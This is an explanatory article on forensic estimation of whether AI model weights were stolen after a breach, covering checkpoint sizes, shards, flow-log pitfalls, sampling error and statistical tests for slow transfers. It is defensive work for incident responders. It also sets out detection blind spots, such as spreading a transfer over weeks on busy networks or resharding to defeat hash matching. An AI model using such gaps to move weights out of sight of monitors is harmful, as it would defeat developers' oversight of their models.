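# Estimating Whether an AI Model Checkpoint Was Stolen After a Suspected Breach

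## Model checkpoints, their sizes, and the questions an investigation must answer

A model checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights at one moment, sometimes with the extra state needed to resume training. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and some of the largest language models have more than a trillion of them. Anyone who has a checkpoint of a finished model and rents enough hardware can run the model without the developer's restrictions or knowledge. A developer that suspects a break-in therefore has to find out whether a checkpoint left its systems, which one, and how much of it was taken.

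Investigators almost never have a direct record of the theft. They usually work from records kept for other purposes, such as the traffic summaries network engineers use to plan capacity and the itemised data transfers cloud providers use for billing. Much of the work is comparing byte counts from these records with the size of the checkpoint that may have been stolen, so size comes first here.

The usual reference for the threat is RAND (2024), a report on securing model weights for which the American research organisation interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies. RAND argues that the weights are the product of everything expensive about a model, namely the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method, so a thief who has them can avoid those expenses. The thief would still need the computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison,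 and the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the structure of the weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

RAND also assumed, based on an outside estimate for GPT-4 from 2023, that frontier models run to terabytes, and reasoned that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Published models have since passed a terabyte, but the assumption now needs some care because developers store each weight in fewer bits than they used to. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a stolen copy can be smaller than the stored file.

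### What the files contain

Almost all the bytes in a finished model's checkpoint are weights, arranged in named arrays called tensors. For example, Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish model files, has a copy of the repository for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026. Of the copy's 118 files, 96 hold weights, and the model's configuration file takes up only 7 kilobytes.

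A training checkpoint holds more than the weights, because the weights alone are not enough to resume a run where it stopped. The run also needs the state of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights after each batch of data. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight: one of the gradients (the directions in which recent batches pushed that weight) and one of their squares. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. The weights, at 32 bits each, take 4 bytes per parameter, and each average takes another 4, for a total of 12. Each of these three arrays takes 621.10 GiB, so together they should take 1,863.29 GiB, allowing for rounding. The actual files took 1,863.33 GiB. The extra 0.04 GiB holds the step counters, random-number state,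 position in the training data and all other metadata.

The figure of 12 bytes per parameter is specific to Olmo-core, and other training systems count differently. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives 14 bytes because its full snapshot also includes the 16-bit working copy of the weights, which Olmo-core leaves out and rebuilds after loading. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports 923 GB for a checkpoint that can resume training and about 225 GB for the 16-bit weights of the same model. The ratio is roughly four, compared with the six expected from 12 bytes against 2. Part of the difference is probably due to the run's frozen layers, which need no optimizer state. An investigator should therefore take the size of a training checkpoint from the developer's own file listing and use the rule of thumb only as a check.

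Confusing units causes errors of a similar size. A GiB is 2<sup>30</sup> bytes and a GB is 10<sup>9</sup>, so the 1,863 GiB checkpoint is 2,001 GB. A TiB is 10 percent larger than a TB, so a 2 TB file is 1.82 TiB. If a storage console uses one unit and a network report uses the other, the same data will seem to have two different sizes, or unrelated data will seem to be the same size.

### One model, several sizes

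For the weights alone the arithmetic is short:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Each parameter takes 2 bytes at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Developers train at higher precision and then often quantize the model, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model takes less memory and costs less to serve. Several versions can be in use at once. Mistral offers its Large 3 model, which has 675 billion parameters, in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit form. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 16-bit files should take about 1.35 TB, and the 8-bit files half that.

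Checkpoints can also be converted from lower to higher precision. *AdNanny* (2026) converted a published 8-bit checkpoint to 16 bits, then trained it further to produce an advertising model. Before that training began, the 16-bit files were larger but held no more information than the 8-bit ones. After training, the model could be saved at either precision.

A checkpoint's file size depends on the precision of its weights as well as their number, and two large open-weight models of 2026 take up only slightly more than half a byte per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts its files at 1.56 TB, or 0.56 bytes per parameter. Its weights are 4-bit, so at exactly half a byte per parameter the files would total 1.4 TB. The rest is presumably the scaling factors that 4-bit formats need and some tensors stored at higher precision. DeepSeek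 V4-Pro, which went onto Hugging Face on 23 April 2026 according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters in 865 GB (4o4-ai, *DeepSeek V4 almost on the frontier a fraction of the price*), or 0.54 bytes per parameter. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks (the experts). The figure is low because DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits and most of the remaining weights at 8, according to a copy of the model card at FriendliAI.

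Kimi K2, an older model from July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured its repository at 958.52 GB. V4-Pro has 60 percent more parameters than K2, but its files are smaller. If an investigator knows only that about 900 GB left the network, the data could be an 8-bit copy of one model, a 4-bit copy of another with nearly twice the parameters, or part of any larger checkpoint.

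### Shards

A large checkpoint consists of shards, separate files that together hold all the tensors, and usually an index that lists which tensor is in which shard. Most of Kimi K3's 96 shards are about 17 GB, but the first is 2.34 GB. DeepSeek's file list for V4-Pro has one shard of 1.85 GB followed by a long run of 13.9 GB shards. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code* listing has 64 shards, mostly of 9.81 GB, ending with three of 4.7 GB, 109 MB and 834 MB. A sequence of sizes like that is fairly distinctive, so it can help identify a checkpoint when a log or a disk preserves file sizes and little else.

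During training, the way a checkpoint is split into files depends on how the model is spread over the GPUs. Each rank, which is one GPU's worker process, writes the part of the model that it holds, and the AdNanny team's conversion likewise produced one shard per rank. If the engineers change the layout, the next save has different files. Tao and colleagues designed their format to handle this problem. Every saved piece is stored with the name of its tensor and its position within that tensor, so software can reassemble the model under any layout. The same weights can therefore exist in two shardings that have no file in common, and a search for known file sizes or known hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) will find only the shardings on the investigator's list.

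### How long a copy takes

Networks count in bits and storage counts in bytes, hence the factor of eight:

transfer time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 / bandwidth in bits per second

For a 2 TB checkpoint, the formula gives 16,000 seconds (about 4.4 hours) over a 1 Gbit/s link and 27 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s link. Sending the same 2 TB evenly over 30 days requires only 6.2 Mbit/s, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. The bandwidth in the formula is the rate that the slowest part of the path actually sustained, which is often well below its rated speed.

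Given these numbers, RAND's point about size needs qualifying. A data-centre link can move a terabyte or two in one night, so size is no obstacle there. It helps the defender only because moving that many bytes without adding to some counter is hard, and only if the developer records the count and knows what is normal.

Rearranging the formula gives an upper limit on the data that could have left by a suspect path, which can rule that path out. Suppose an intruder controlled a machine for one hour, and its only outbound connection was a 1 Gbit/s link. At most 450 GB could have left by that path, so a complete 2 TB copy did not. For an intrusion of several weeks, the limit is useless because the same link can carry 486 TB in 45 days.

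### Where the copies are, and how they could leave

A checkpoint is rarely stored in only one place. During training, the system that Han and colleagues describe keeps recovery data in the memory of the machine that produced it, in the memory of a neighbouring machine, and in remote persistent storage, where the complete snapshots end up. That remote storage is often an object store, a cloud service that holds files as named objects in containers called buckets and serves them over web requests. The developer copies weights from there to each inference region, a data centre or group of them that answers requests, so that customers can use the model at all hours. Evaluation teams also load weights onto their own machines for testing. Backups hold older checkpoints, sometimes after everyone has forgotten them.

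Each of these places may have its own permissions and logging. The training bucket tends to get the most attention, while a test machine with a local copy of the same weights may log very little. An investigator therefore needs an inventory of copies before analyzing any logs, since an empty log for the main bucket is not evidence that a copy elsewhere was left untouched.

The routes out are few enough to name:

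- a download straight from the object store to the internet, by someone with working credentials
- a copy onto a machine inside the developer's network, and from that machine to the outside
- a copy within the cloud provider, from the developer's bucket to a bucket in another customer's account
- the sharing of a disk snapshot or a backup with an outside account
- a physical drive

These routes leave evidence in different records. Flow records, which summarise network conversations (addresses, ports, times, packets and bytes, but not content), work well for the second route. They may show no trace of a copy made within the cloud provider, where the storage logs and the bill matter more. If the checkpoint was copied to a drive, the investigator depends on traces left on the machine and records of who entered the building.

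### An invented example

The rest of the analysis uses one invented case with fixed numbers. A developer stores a model of 1 trillion parameters in three forms.

| Form (invented example) | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Steady rate over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit checkpoint | 2 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 6.2 Mbit/s |
| 8-bit serving copy | 1 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 3.1 Mbit/s |
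| Training checkpoint with optimizer state | 12 | 12 TB | 26.7 hours | 37 Mbit/s |

The 16-bit checkpoint is 2 TB, split into 400 shards of 5 GB each. A second copy is stored in an inference region where the developer never turned on data-access logs, the audit logs that record individual reads and writes of stored objects.

The hypothetical developer then discovers an intruder. The exposure window, which runs from the intruder's earliest possible entry to confirmed removal, is 45 days. Flow records survive for only the last 30 of those days because the system deleted older ones on schedule.

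So the evidence doesn't cover the inference region or the first 15 days. Both gaps are large relative to the checkpoint's size. In 15 days, a 1 Gbit/s link could carry the 2 TB checkpoint 81 times.

### Four claims that reports run together

When a developer announces that an intruder "accessed" its model weights, the word can mean any of the following:

1. The intruder could reach the file. Some account or machine under the intruder's control had both the permission and the network path to read it.
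2. The intruder opened the file. At least one read of at least one shard succeeded.
3. The intruder read all of it. The reads covered every byte of every shard.
4. The intruder moved it outside. The bytes went to a place that the developer does not control.

Showing that an intruder could reach a checkpoint is easiest, but it is also the least informative. An intruder with an administrator's account can reach nearly everything, including every checkpoint in the company, even those the intruder never noticed. Opening a shard is an event that happened at a specific time, but in the invented example one shard is only 5 GB of a 2 TB checkpoint, or 0.25%. An intruder who only listed the shard names or read the index did not open even one shard.

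To show that someone read the whole checkpoint, an investigator needs the read coverage, which is the share of the checkpoint's bytes that a given identity read, according to the logs. Read coverage differs from the volume of reads. An account that reads 200 of the invented checkpoint's 400 shards twice has read 2 TB, the size of the whole checkpoint, but has covered only half of it.

Egress is the movement of data out of a defined network boundary, so the report has to name the boundary. A transfer from the training cluster to an evaluation machine is egress for the cluster but an internal movement for the company. An intruder may also read all the shards without getting them out, for instance by staging them (gathering them on one internal machine before sending them out) and losing access before the transfer starts.

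Each of the four claims depends on the ones before it, since bytes must be read before they can leave. But the logs may not record every step, so a lack of logged evidence for an earlier claim does not rule out a later one. Suppose a legitimate evaluation job loads all 400 shards onto a test machine, and an intruder already on that machine copies them from its local disk. The object store's log then contains one complete read, by the evaluation job, and none by any account the intruder used. The intruder's read coverage is zero even though the whole checkpoint has been stolen. In the inference region of the invented example, the storage log can neither support nor rule out theft, and an investigator could find 2 TB of unexplained egress from the region without any recorded reads.

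## Measuring outbound traffic with flow records

A stolen checkpoint has to cross the developer's network boundary unless the thief carries it out on a drive or copies it inside the cloud provider. Flow records are often the best surviving evidence of that crossing. Determining which traffic the records omit or count twice, and how much of the total was legitimate, is harder than adding up their byte counts.

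### From packets to records

Networks carry data in packets, usually of at most 1,500 bytes. Cisco's NetFlow is the best-known system for summarising them. According to IBM, NetFlow version 5 had a fixed set of fields, version 9 let operators choose their own, and IPFIX, a standard based on version 9, has become the industry norm. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that share certain properties and pass a point in the network during a certain interval. These properties are traditionally the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. A connection therefore consists of two flows, one in each direction.

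The router keeps a table of current flows in memory. When a packet arrives, the router looks for an entry with the same five values. If it finds one, it adds 1 to the entry's packet count and the packet's length to its byte count. Otherwise it starts a new entry. Eventually it closes the entry and sends it as a record, with the times of the first and last packets, to a server called a collector.

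An entry usually closes when one of two timers expires. The inactive timeout closes an entry after a set period without packets, and the active timeout closes one that has been open for a set time, even if packets are still arriving. With an active timeout of 30 minutes, the 4.4-hour copy of the hypothetical 2 TB checkpoint over one 1 Gbit/s connection would produce nine records, none larger than 225 GB. A search for a single record the size of the checkpoint would find nothing, so the investigator has to group records by address and add up their byte counts.

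Cloud providers split flows into records at fixed aggregation intervals, from a few seconds to 15 minutes. The length of the interval doesn't change the byte total, but it limits how precisely an investigator can tell when a transfer happened.

Totaling flow records correctly depends on what the byte field counts. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, each update to a flow counts the bytes since the previous update, so the updates can be added together. Some IPFIX devices export a running total, and adding those values would count the early bytes many times. The total also depends on which direction of traffic is counted. Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs* gives an example of a connection that carried 5,256,000 bytes in both directions combined. The source in that example is an outside machine, so the 4,637,952 bytes that left the virtual network are recorded as "bytes received". An investigator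 who took "bytes sent" to mean egress would count only 618,048 bytes.

### Lost records

A busy router may leave some packets out of its flow records, and it may drop finished records before sending them. Records can also get lost on the way to the collector, especially if they travel over UDP, a transport protocol that does not resend lost messages. IPFIX messages carry a sequence number that counts the records sent so far, so if it jumps by 200 more than it should, 200 records are missing, but the number of bytes of traffic they covered is unknown. The standard (Claise et al.) also defines optional reports that give the number of packets and bytes the router left out or failed to export, and the period in which this happened.

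Hofstede, Celeda and colleagues warn in *Flow Monitoring Explained* that someone who doesn't understand every stage of the process may lose data without noticing. If the collector neither checked nor stored the sequence numbers, nobody can check them afterwards.

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, marks some of the gaps in its flow records. According to *Flow log records*, a status of NODATA means there was no traffic on that network interface during the interval, while SKIPDATA means AWS failed to capture some of the traffic because of a capacity limit or an internal error. Neither kind of record has a byte count, so a query that adds up bytes treats both as zero. One SKIPDATA record can represent several lost flows, according to *Flow log record examples*. If AWS skipped some flow logs, its billing tool counts more than the customer received, according to *Flow log limitations*. The difference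 gives a rough number of missing records, but not their bytes.

Responders can also cause a gap in the flow records. Microsoft warns that Azure virtual network flow logs stop working when a customer changes the access keys of the storage account that receives them, and don't resume until someone disables and re-enables them. Changing keys is one of the first things a company does after a break-in, so an Azure customer may stop collecting flow records just as it starts to need them.

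### Sampling

Many routers examine only one packet in every N and build the flow table from those. The estimate of the full volume is then

estimated bytes = sampled bytes × N

where N is the sampling rate, for example 1,000 if the router examines 1 packet in 1,000. Researchers have long studied how far such records can be trusted. An early example is Duffield, Lund and Thorup (2002), in *Properties and prediction of flow statistics from sampled packet streams*. The error formulas are standard statistics, and Sachs and Raz (2025), in *VPC Flow Logs*, a paper about Google Cloud's records, give them for 95% confidence:

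relative error of the packet count ≈ 1.96 × √(1/c)

relative error of the byte count ≈ 1.96 × √((CV² + 1)/c)

Here c is the number of sampled packets, and CV is the standard deviation of the packet sizes divided by their mean. The square root arises because the number of packets in a random sample that averages c packets varies by about √c from one draw to the next, which is 1/√c of the count. The byte count has additional error because the sample may contain too many or too few large packets.

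A 2 TB transfer in 1,500-byte packets contains 1.33 billion packets, and sampling 1 in 1,000 yields about 1.33 million of them. The standard error is 1/√1,330,000, or 0.09%, so the 95% margin is 0.17%, or 3.4 GB. Variation in packet size (CV) adds almost nothing to this error because nearly all packets in a bulk transfer are full-size. If half the packets had 1,500 bytes and half had 50, the error would be 37% larger, which is still negligible. A single 5 GB shard yields about 3,300 samples, enough to measure its size to within 3.4%.

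Sampled records are unreliable for short flows. When one packet in 1,000 is sampled, a flow of 10 packets has only a 1% chance of appearing at all, and if one of its packets is sampled, the flow's size will be estimated at 1,000 packets. Sampled records can therefore measure a bulk transfer very well and still contain no trace of the intruder's first login or of the short connections used to give commands. An investigator should not date the intrusion by the first suspicious record in a sampled log.

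Google Cloud samples traffic twice. The first sampling rate depends on how busy the physical machine is, and the customer cannot control it. Sachs and Raz report that it ranges from every packet on a quiet machine to 1 in 1,000 on a machine with very heavy traffic. They rank machines from the highest sampling rate to the lowest, and at the 99.9th percentile they report an accuracy of 46% for a total of 10,000 packets and 99% for 100 million. The first stage therefore hardly affects the measurement of a transfer as large as a stolen checkpoint.

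The second stage may matter more. It discards a share of the finished log entries, and Google scales up the rest to compensate. Sachs and Raz multiply the two rates, so that sampling 10% of packets and keeping 50% of entries gives an effective rate of 5%, and they use the same error formula as before. This treats the packets in a discarded entry as if each had been dropped independently, which probably understates the error for a single large transfer, because each entry may hold many packets. If Google keeps each entry with a probability of one half, the standard error from this stage is about 1/√m for m entries of equal size. A 4.4-hour transfer over one connection produces 3,200 entries at five-second intervals, for an error of 1.8%, but only 18 entries at 15-minute intervals, for an error of 24%. Spreading the transfer over more connections or more days creates more entries and reduces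 the error.

### What the three large clouds record

The table compares AWS, Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* and Microsoft on the settings that affect a byte total.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets counted | Describes no sampling | A sample, scaled up to estimate the full traffic | All IP flows, according to Microsoft |
| Time covered by one record | Up to 10 minutes by default, 1 minute on newer machines or by choice | 5 seconds by default, up to 15 minutes | An update every 5 minutes and one at the end |
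| Missing records | Marks skipped records SKIPDATA | Discards 50% or 0% of entries by default, depending on which programming interface created the log | Describes no marker for skipped records |
| Risk of overcounting | The same traffic on several interfaces | Packets that the firewall then blocks | Duplicates from an older type of log |

Azure may skip some records even though its page doesn't mention it, so the Azure column may look cleaner than it should. AWS customers can at least see where their gaps are. Google's estimates are good for large totals if the investigator finds out what share of entries the customer kept.

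Flow records can overstate how much data left the network. Google Cloud samples outbound packets before applying firewall rules, so its records can include an attempted transfer that the firewall blocked. For records of dropped traffic, Google Cloud's *About VPC Flow Logs records* describes a field that indicates whether the reported byte count includes the dropped packets. In Azure, network security group flow logs and virtual network flow logs may record the same traffic if both are active. Customers have been unable to create new network security group flow logs since June 2025, but existing ones can run until September 2027, according to Microsoft's *Flow logging for network security groups*.

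None of the three providers logs every packet in the customer's network. The traffic that AWS leaves out is mostly housekeeping, such as address assignment and time synchronisation. Google does not support flow logs on subnets that it reserves for load-balancer proxies.

### Addresses that hide the source

Machines in a private network often reach the internet through a NAT gateway, which replaces each machine's private address with its own, so records made on the outer side of the gateway list the gateway as the source of all traffic. An AWS example shows one outbound connection to an internet host at three points: leaving the private machine, entering the gateway, and leaving the gateway. The record of traffic entering the gateway is the useful one for attribution because it can hold both the private machine's address and the final destination. The final destination is in the pkt-dstaddr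 field, which the default format does not include. AWS customers can't add fields to an existing flow log. They have to delete it and create a new one, which doesn't add the field to records of past traffic.

Those three records also cause double counting. If an investigator adds up all records whose final destination is the outside host, 100 GB of traffic becomes 300 GB. Keeping only records marked as egress still gives 200 GB, because the data leaves both the machine and the gateway. The investigator can avoid this by measuring volume at one place, ideally the outer side of the gateway, and using records from everywhere else only to identify the machine that sent the data.

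A proxy makes attribution harder because it accepts a connection from the inside and opens a separate one to the outside, so the two flows may have no addresses or ports in common. The proxy's log normally links them. Without it, the investigator has to match flows by time and volume, which works for a terabyte sent through an idle proxy at night but not for small transfers at a busy hour.

A cloud provider may also give a deleted machine's private address to a new one within minutes, so identifying a machine from a flow record requires the time of the record and a history of which machine had the address then. In June 2026 AWS added flow record fields for a machine's tags and the next interface on the path, according to AWS's *How do I use VPC Flow Logs tag and next-hop fields*. These fields help only if the customer set up a log that included them before the intrusion.

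### Total traffic minus explained traffic

Flow records are detailed but may be incomplete. Every router also counts all the bytes that each of its interfaces sends, whether or not it samples traffic or creates flow records. A monitoring system reads these interface counters every few minutes and stores the change since the last reading, which gives the total bytes sent but no addresses.

Counters return to zero when a router restarts. Older 32-bit counters also overflow and return to zero after every 4.3 GB. At 1 Gbit/s that takes 34 seconds, so a system that reads the counter every five minutes would miss most of the traffic. Modern 64-bit counters don't have this overflow problem.

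With a reliable total, the investigator can calculate

unattributed egress = total outbound bytes − outbound bytes explained by known services

The remainder is an upper bound on the amount of data stolen by that route, as long as the investigator subtracts only legitimate traffic. It includes any stolen bytes that left through those interfaces, but it may also include legitimate traffic that nobody has identified yet, so it isn't an estimate of the amount stolen.

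The estimate depends on subtracting only legitimate traffic. Traffic to a familiar destination may not be legitimate, since an outsider can rent storage from the same cloud provider that holds the company's backups. It is safer to take each service's volume from its own records, such as the backup software's job log, and compare it with the flow records. If the flow records show 3 TB going to the backup site and the backup software sent only 2 TB, the other 1 TB belongs in the remainder.

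The investigator should also compare the interface's counters with the sum of all its flow records. The two totals should agree once they are on the same basis. If the counter total is much higher, flow records are missing, and the bytes they would have described are in the remainder with no address recorded.

In a rented cloud network, the customer can't read the provider's router counters, so the total for outbound traffic has to come from the flow records or the bill.

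### Putting both sides on the same basis

A backup program's log records the amount of file data sent, while a router also counts the overhead of sending it. A full packet of 1,500 bytes typically holds 1,448 bytes of data and 52 bytes of addressing and control information. Ethernet, the usual link technology, adds another 18 bytes, so the router counts 1,518 bytes for every 1,448 bytes of data, a factor of 1.048. Flow records usually leave out the Ethernet bytes, which lowers the factor to 1.036. Encryption adds roughly another 0.1%.

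The correction is small, but it applies to both the suspicious traffic and the explained traffic, which is usually much larger. The invented example shows how much error this can cause. The routers connecting the training network to the outside have counter readings for the same 30 days as the flow records, and these show 21.40 TB of outbound traffic.

| Outbound traffic over 30 days (invented example) | File data, from the service's own log | Bytes at the router |
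|---|---|---|
| Off-site backups of code and datasets | 12.00 TB | 12.58 TB |
| Experiment results sent to company offices | 5.82 TB | 6.10 TB |
| Software, monitoring and staff traffic | 1.57 TB | 1.65 TB |
| Total explained | 19.39 TB | 20.33 TB |
| Interface counters | | 21.40 TB |
| Unattributed egress | | **1.07 TB** |

Subtracting the uncorrected 19.39 TB would have left 2.01 TB, almost exactly the size of the 16-bit checkpoint. This would have looked like strong evidence that the whole checkpoint had been stolen, but nearly half of the 2.01 TB would have been packet headers from ordinary backups and office traffic.

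The 1.07 TB also includes overhead. Dividing by 1.048 gives about 1.02 TB of file data, so at most 51% of the 2 TB checkpoint could have left by this route, assuming the intruder didn't compress it. The 1 TB serving copy would fit, although the similar size alone doesn't prove that it was the data sent.

### What could move the 1.07 TB

Retransmitted packets can make the remainder too large. If a packet is lost after it passes the router, the sender transmits it again and the router counts it twice, while the backup software's log counts it once. If the known services resent 1% of their packets, that would account for 0.20 TB of the remainder.

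Downloads also add outbound traffic, because the receiver sends small acknowledgements back. With one 70-byte acknowledgement for every two full packets, downloading 10 TB of training data creates up to 0.24 TB of outbound traffic, none of which appears in a log of files sent. These two corrections would reduce the remainder in the example to 0.63 TB. Counting any legitimate service missing from the list would lower it further.

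Errors that understate the remainder matter more, because they make the upper bound too low and could falsely reassure investigators. If the backups had travelled over a private link that allows 9,000-byte packets, their overhead would be less than 1%. They would then account for only 12.09 TB instead of 12.58 TB, and the remainder would rise to 1.56 TB. The error could be larger if the backup program logged file sizes before compression, as some do. If it logged 12.00 TB but sent only 11 TB, the remainder would be 2.12 TB, enough for the complete 16-bit checkpoint.

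Flow records can settle both questions. Dividing a flow's byte count by its packet count gives the average packet size, and the total sent to the backup site shows whether the log is right. In the example, the records show 12.43 TB sent to the backup site in packets averaging close to 1,500 bytes, as expected for 12.00 TB of data. Both errors are unlikely, so 1.07 TB remains an upper bound for these routers over these 30 days.

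Sampling hardly affects this result. If the routers sampled 1 packet in 1,000, the 95% margin of error on 1.07 TB would be about 2.5 GB, roughly a hundredth of the possible error from acknowledgements alone. Checking the list of known services is a better use of time than refining the sampling estimate.

The next step is to break the remainder down by machine, destination and date, starting with machines that had access to a checkpoint. A destination that received hundreds of gigabytes in one night would stand out. But 1.07 TB spread evenly over the 30 days is only 36 GB a day, about 5% of the training network's normal outbound traffic.

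## Detecting a transfer spread over weeks

An extra 36 GB a day would nearly double a small network's traffic but go unnoticed on a large one. Whether investigators can detect a slow transfer depends on how much the other traffic varies from day to day. They can measure that variation and calculate the smallest transfer they could expect to notice.

### The same 2 TB on two networks

A baseline describes a network's normal traffic, usually with the average number of bytes sent per day and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from that average. The baseline should come from days when the intruder was certainly absent.

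If an intruder takes the 2 TB checkpoint in equal parts over the 45-day exposure window, the transfer adds about 44 GB a day. The table shows the effect on two more invented networks, a small training network and a public API gateway (the servers that receive customers' requests to a model and return its answers). The figures ignore packet overhead and assume that each day's traffic is independent of the previous day's.

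| Both networks invented | Training network | Public API gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic per day | 50 GB | 40 TB |
| Standard deviation of one day | 10 GB | 2 TB |
| 44 GB, in standard deviations of one day | 4.4 | 0.02 |
| Normal traffic over 45 days | 2.25 TB | 1,800 TB |
| Standard deviation of the 45-day total | 67 GB | 13.4 TB |
| 2 TB, in standard deviations of that total | 30 | 0.15 |
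| Smallest total that a test would reliably detect | 0.24 TB | 48 TB |

On the training network, it is enough to raise an alarm on any day when traffic is more than 3 standard deviations above average. This will catch over 90% of the days of the theft. If normal daily traffic follows a bell curve, it will give a false alarm about once every two years.

On the gateway, the theft adds only 0.1% to each day's traffic. Adding up the days helps somewhat, because the stolen bytes grow in proportion to the number of days, n, while random variation grows only with its square root:

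standard deviation of an n-day total = σ × √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gateway's daily total. Over 45 days, the total has a standard deviation of 13.4 TB, so the missing 2 TB is still far too small to detect.

To calculate the smallest detectable transfer, the investigator has to choose two error rates. For a test that gives a false alarm 1% of the time and catches a real transfer 90% of the time,

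smallest detectable total ≈ 3.6 × σ × √n

where 3.6 is the sum of the bell-curve values for those two rates, 2.33 and 1.28. For the gateway this comes to 48 TB, or 24 copies of the checkpoint. A normal total there is no evidence that the checkpoint stayed inside. The real limit is even higher, because the formula assumes that the investigator knows the normal average exactly. Estimating it from another 45 days raises the limit to 68 TB.

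Real gateways may carry much less traffic than this one. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that normal traffic in and out of inference providers' data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. If a gateway sent 1 TB a day with the same 5% variation, the stolen 2 TB would be 6 standard deviations of the 45-day total, which is easy to detect.

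Unusual days in the baseline can hide a theft. One legitimate upload of 500 GB in a 90-day baseline would raise the small training network's standard deviation from 10 GB to about 48 GB, so the theft would add 0.9 standard deviations a day instead of 4.4. Investigators should explain and remove such days first, or use a measure of variation that a few extreme days hardly affect, such as the median distance from the median.

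### The cumulative-sum test

In the running example, the developer's own training network is between these two extremes. It sent 21.40 TB in 30 days, or 713 GB a day. If its daily standard deviation is 70 GB, an extra 36 GB a day is only half a standard deviation, which no sensible daily alarm would catch. Over 30 days, that extra traffic adds up to the 1.07 TB of unattributed egress, which is 2.8 standard deviations of the 30-day total.

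A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is designed for this situation. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, the documentation of a statistics program, recommends such charts for small shifts, including gradual drifts. The investigator keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each day they add the amount by which traffic exceeded the average, measured in standard deviations, and subtract a small allowance. If the score falls below zero, they reset it to zero. As a formula:

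S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + (x<sub>t</sub> − μ)/σ − k)

Here S<sub>t</sub> is the score on day t, x<sub>t</sub> is that day's traffic, μ is the normal average and k is the allowance. An alarm goes off when the score passes the threshold h. On normal days the allowance pulls the score back towards zero, but a lasting increase in traffic larger than k pushes the score up day after day.

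The allowance should be half the shift the investigator wants to detect. SigmaXL, another statistics program, defaults to k = 0.5 and h = 5, which suit a shift of one standard deviation. With these settings, the theft on the small training network would trigger an alarm on about the second day. On the gateway, the theft adds only 0.02 standard deviations a day, far less than the allowance, so the score would be almost the same as without a theft.

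For the developer's own network, k = 0.25 is a better choice because the shift is half a standard deviation. With h = 8, a standard approximation gives an average of 29 days to an alarm and about one false alarm every two years. The default settings would take 38 days on average, which is longer than the surviving records cover. When an alarm occurs, the last day the score was zero is a rough estimate of when the transfer began.

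The developer in the example has no clean baseline, because all the surviving records fall within the exposure window. A steady theft would raise the average along with the daily values, so the test would find no shift.

The days after the intruder's removal can serve as a baseline instead. The response to a break-in also changes traffic, for example when investigators copy disk images to an outside firm, so comparing unattributed traffic is better than comparing the total. If about 36 GB a day is still unattributed afterwards, the cause is probably acknowledgements or a forgotten service. If unattributed traffic drops to nearly zero on the day of removal, theft becomes much more likely.

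### Testing whether days are independent

Multiplying by √n is correct only if a busy day doesn't make the next day more likely to be busy. Real traffic often breaks this rule, for example when a project uploads its results for a week. The investigator can test for this problem with the correlation between each day and the next:

r = Σ(x<sub>t</sub> − μ)(x<sub>t+1</sub> − μ) / Σ(x<sub>t</sub> − μ)²

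If the days are independent, r is close to 0, and with a 90-day baseline it falls between about −0.21 and 0.21 in 95% of cases. Weekly patterns need to be removed first, by comparing Mondays with Mondays and so on, because quiet weekends create their own correlations and inflate σ.

If r is positive and the correlation fades steadily over the following days, the standard deviation of a long total is larger by a factor of about

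√((1 + r) / (1 − r))

An r of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.73. This makes no practical difference in the two extreme cases, where the theft falls from 30 to 17 standard deviations on the small training network and from 0.15 to 0.09 on the gateway. But in the running example, the 1.07 TB total falls from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.6, which is no longer unusual. The CUSUM test would also give false alarms much more often than once every two years.

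A more direct check is to split a year of older traffic into 45-day blocks and see how much their totals vary. A year has only eight such blocks, so the result is rough, but it includes slow changes that the day-to-day correlation misses. Growth matters most on the gateway, where 2 TB is 0.11% of the 45-day total. If a forecast of customer demand were wrong by 0.11%, the error would hide the transfer of a whole checkpoint or look like one that never happened.

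### Looking back over the full window

An investigator working after the fact can see the whole period at once and doesn't need to rely on total traffic. The most useful step is usually to add up the bytes sent to each destination over the full window. If the invented gateway served a million addresses, each would receive an average of 1.8 GB in 45 days, and an address that received 2 TB would have more than 1,000 times the average. A daily list of the largest recipients could easily miss that address, since its average of 44 GB a day may be normal for a big customer.

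Some big customers will legitimately receive terabytes, so the investigator needs to check the largest totals against each customer's use. Grouping addresses by customer account, hosting company and the date they first appeared also helps, because one recipient may use several addresses.

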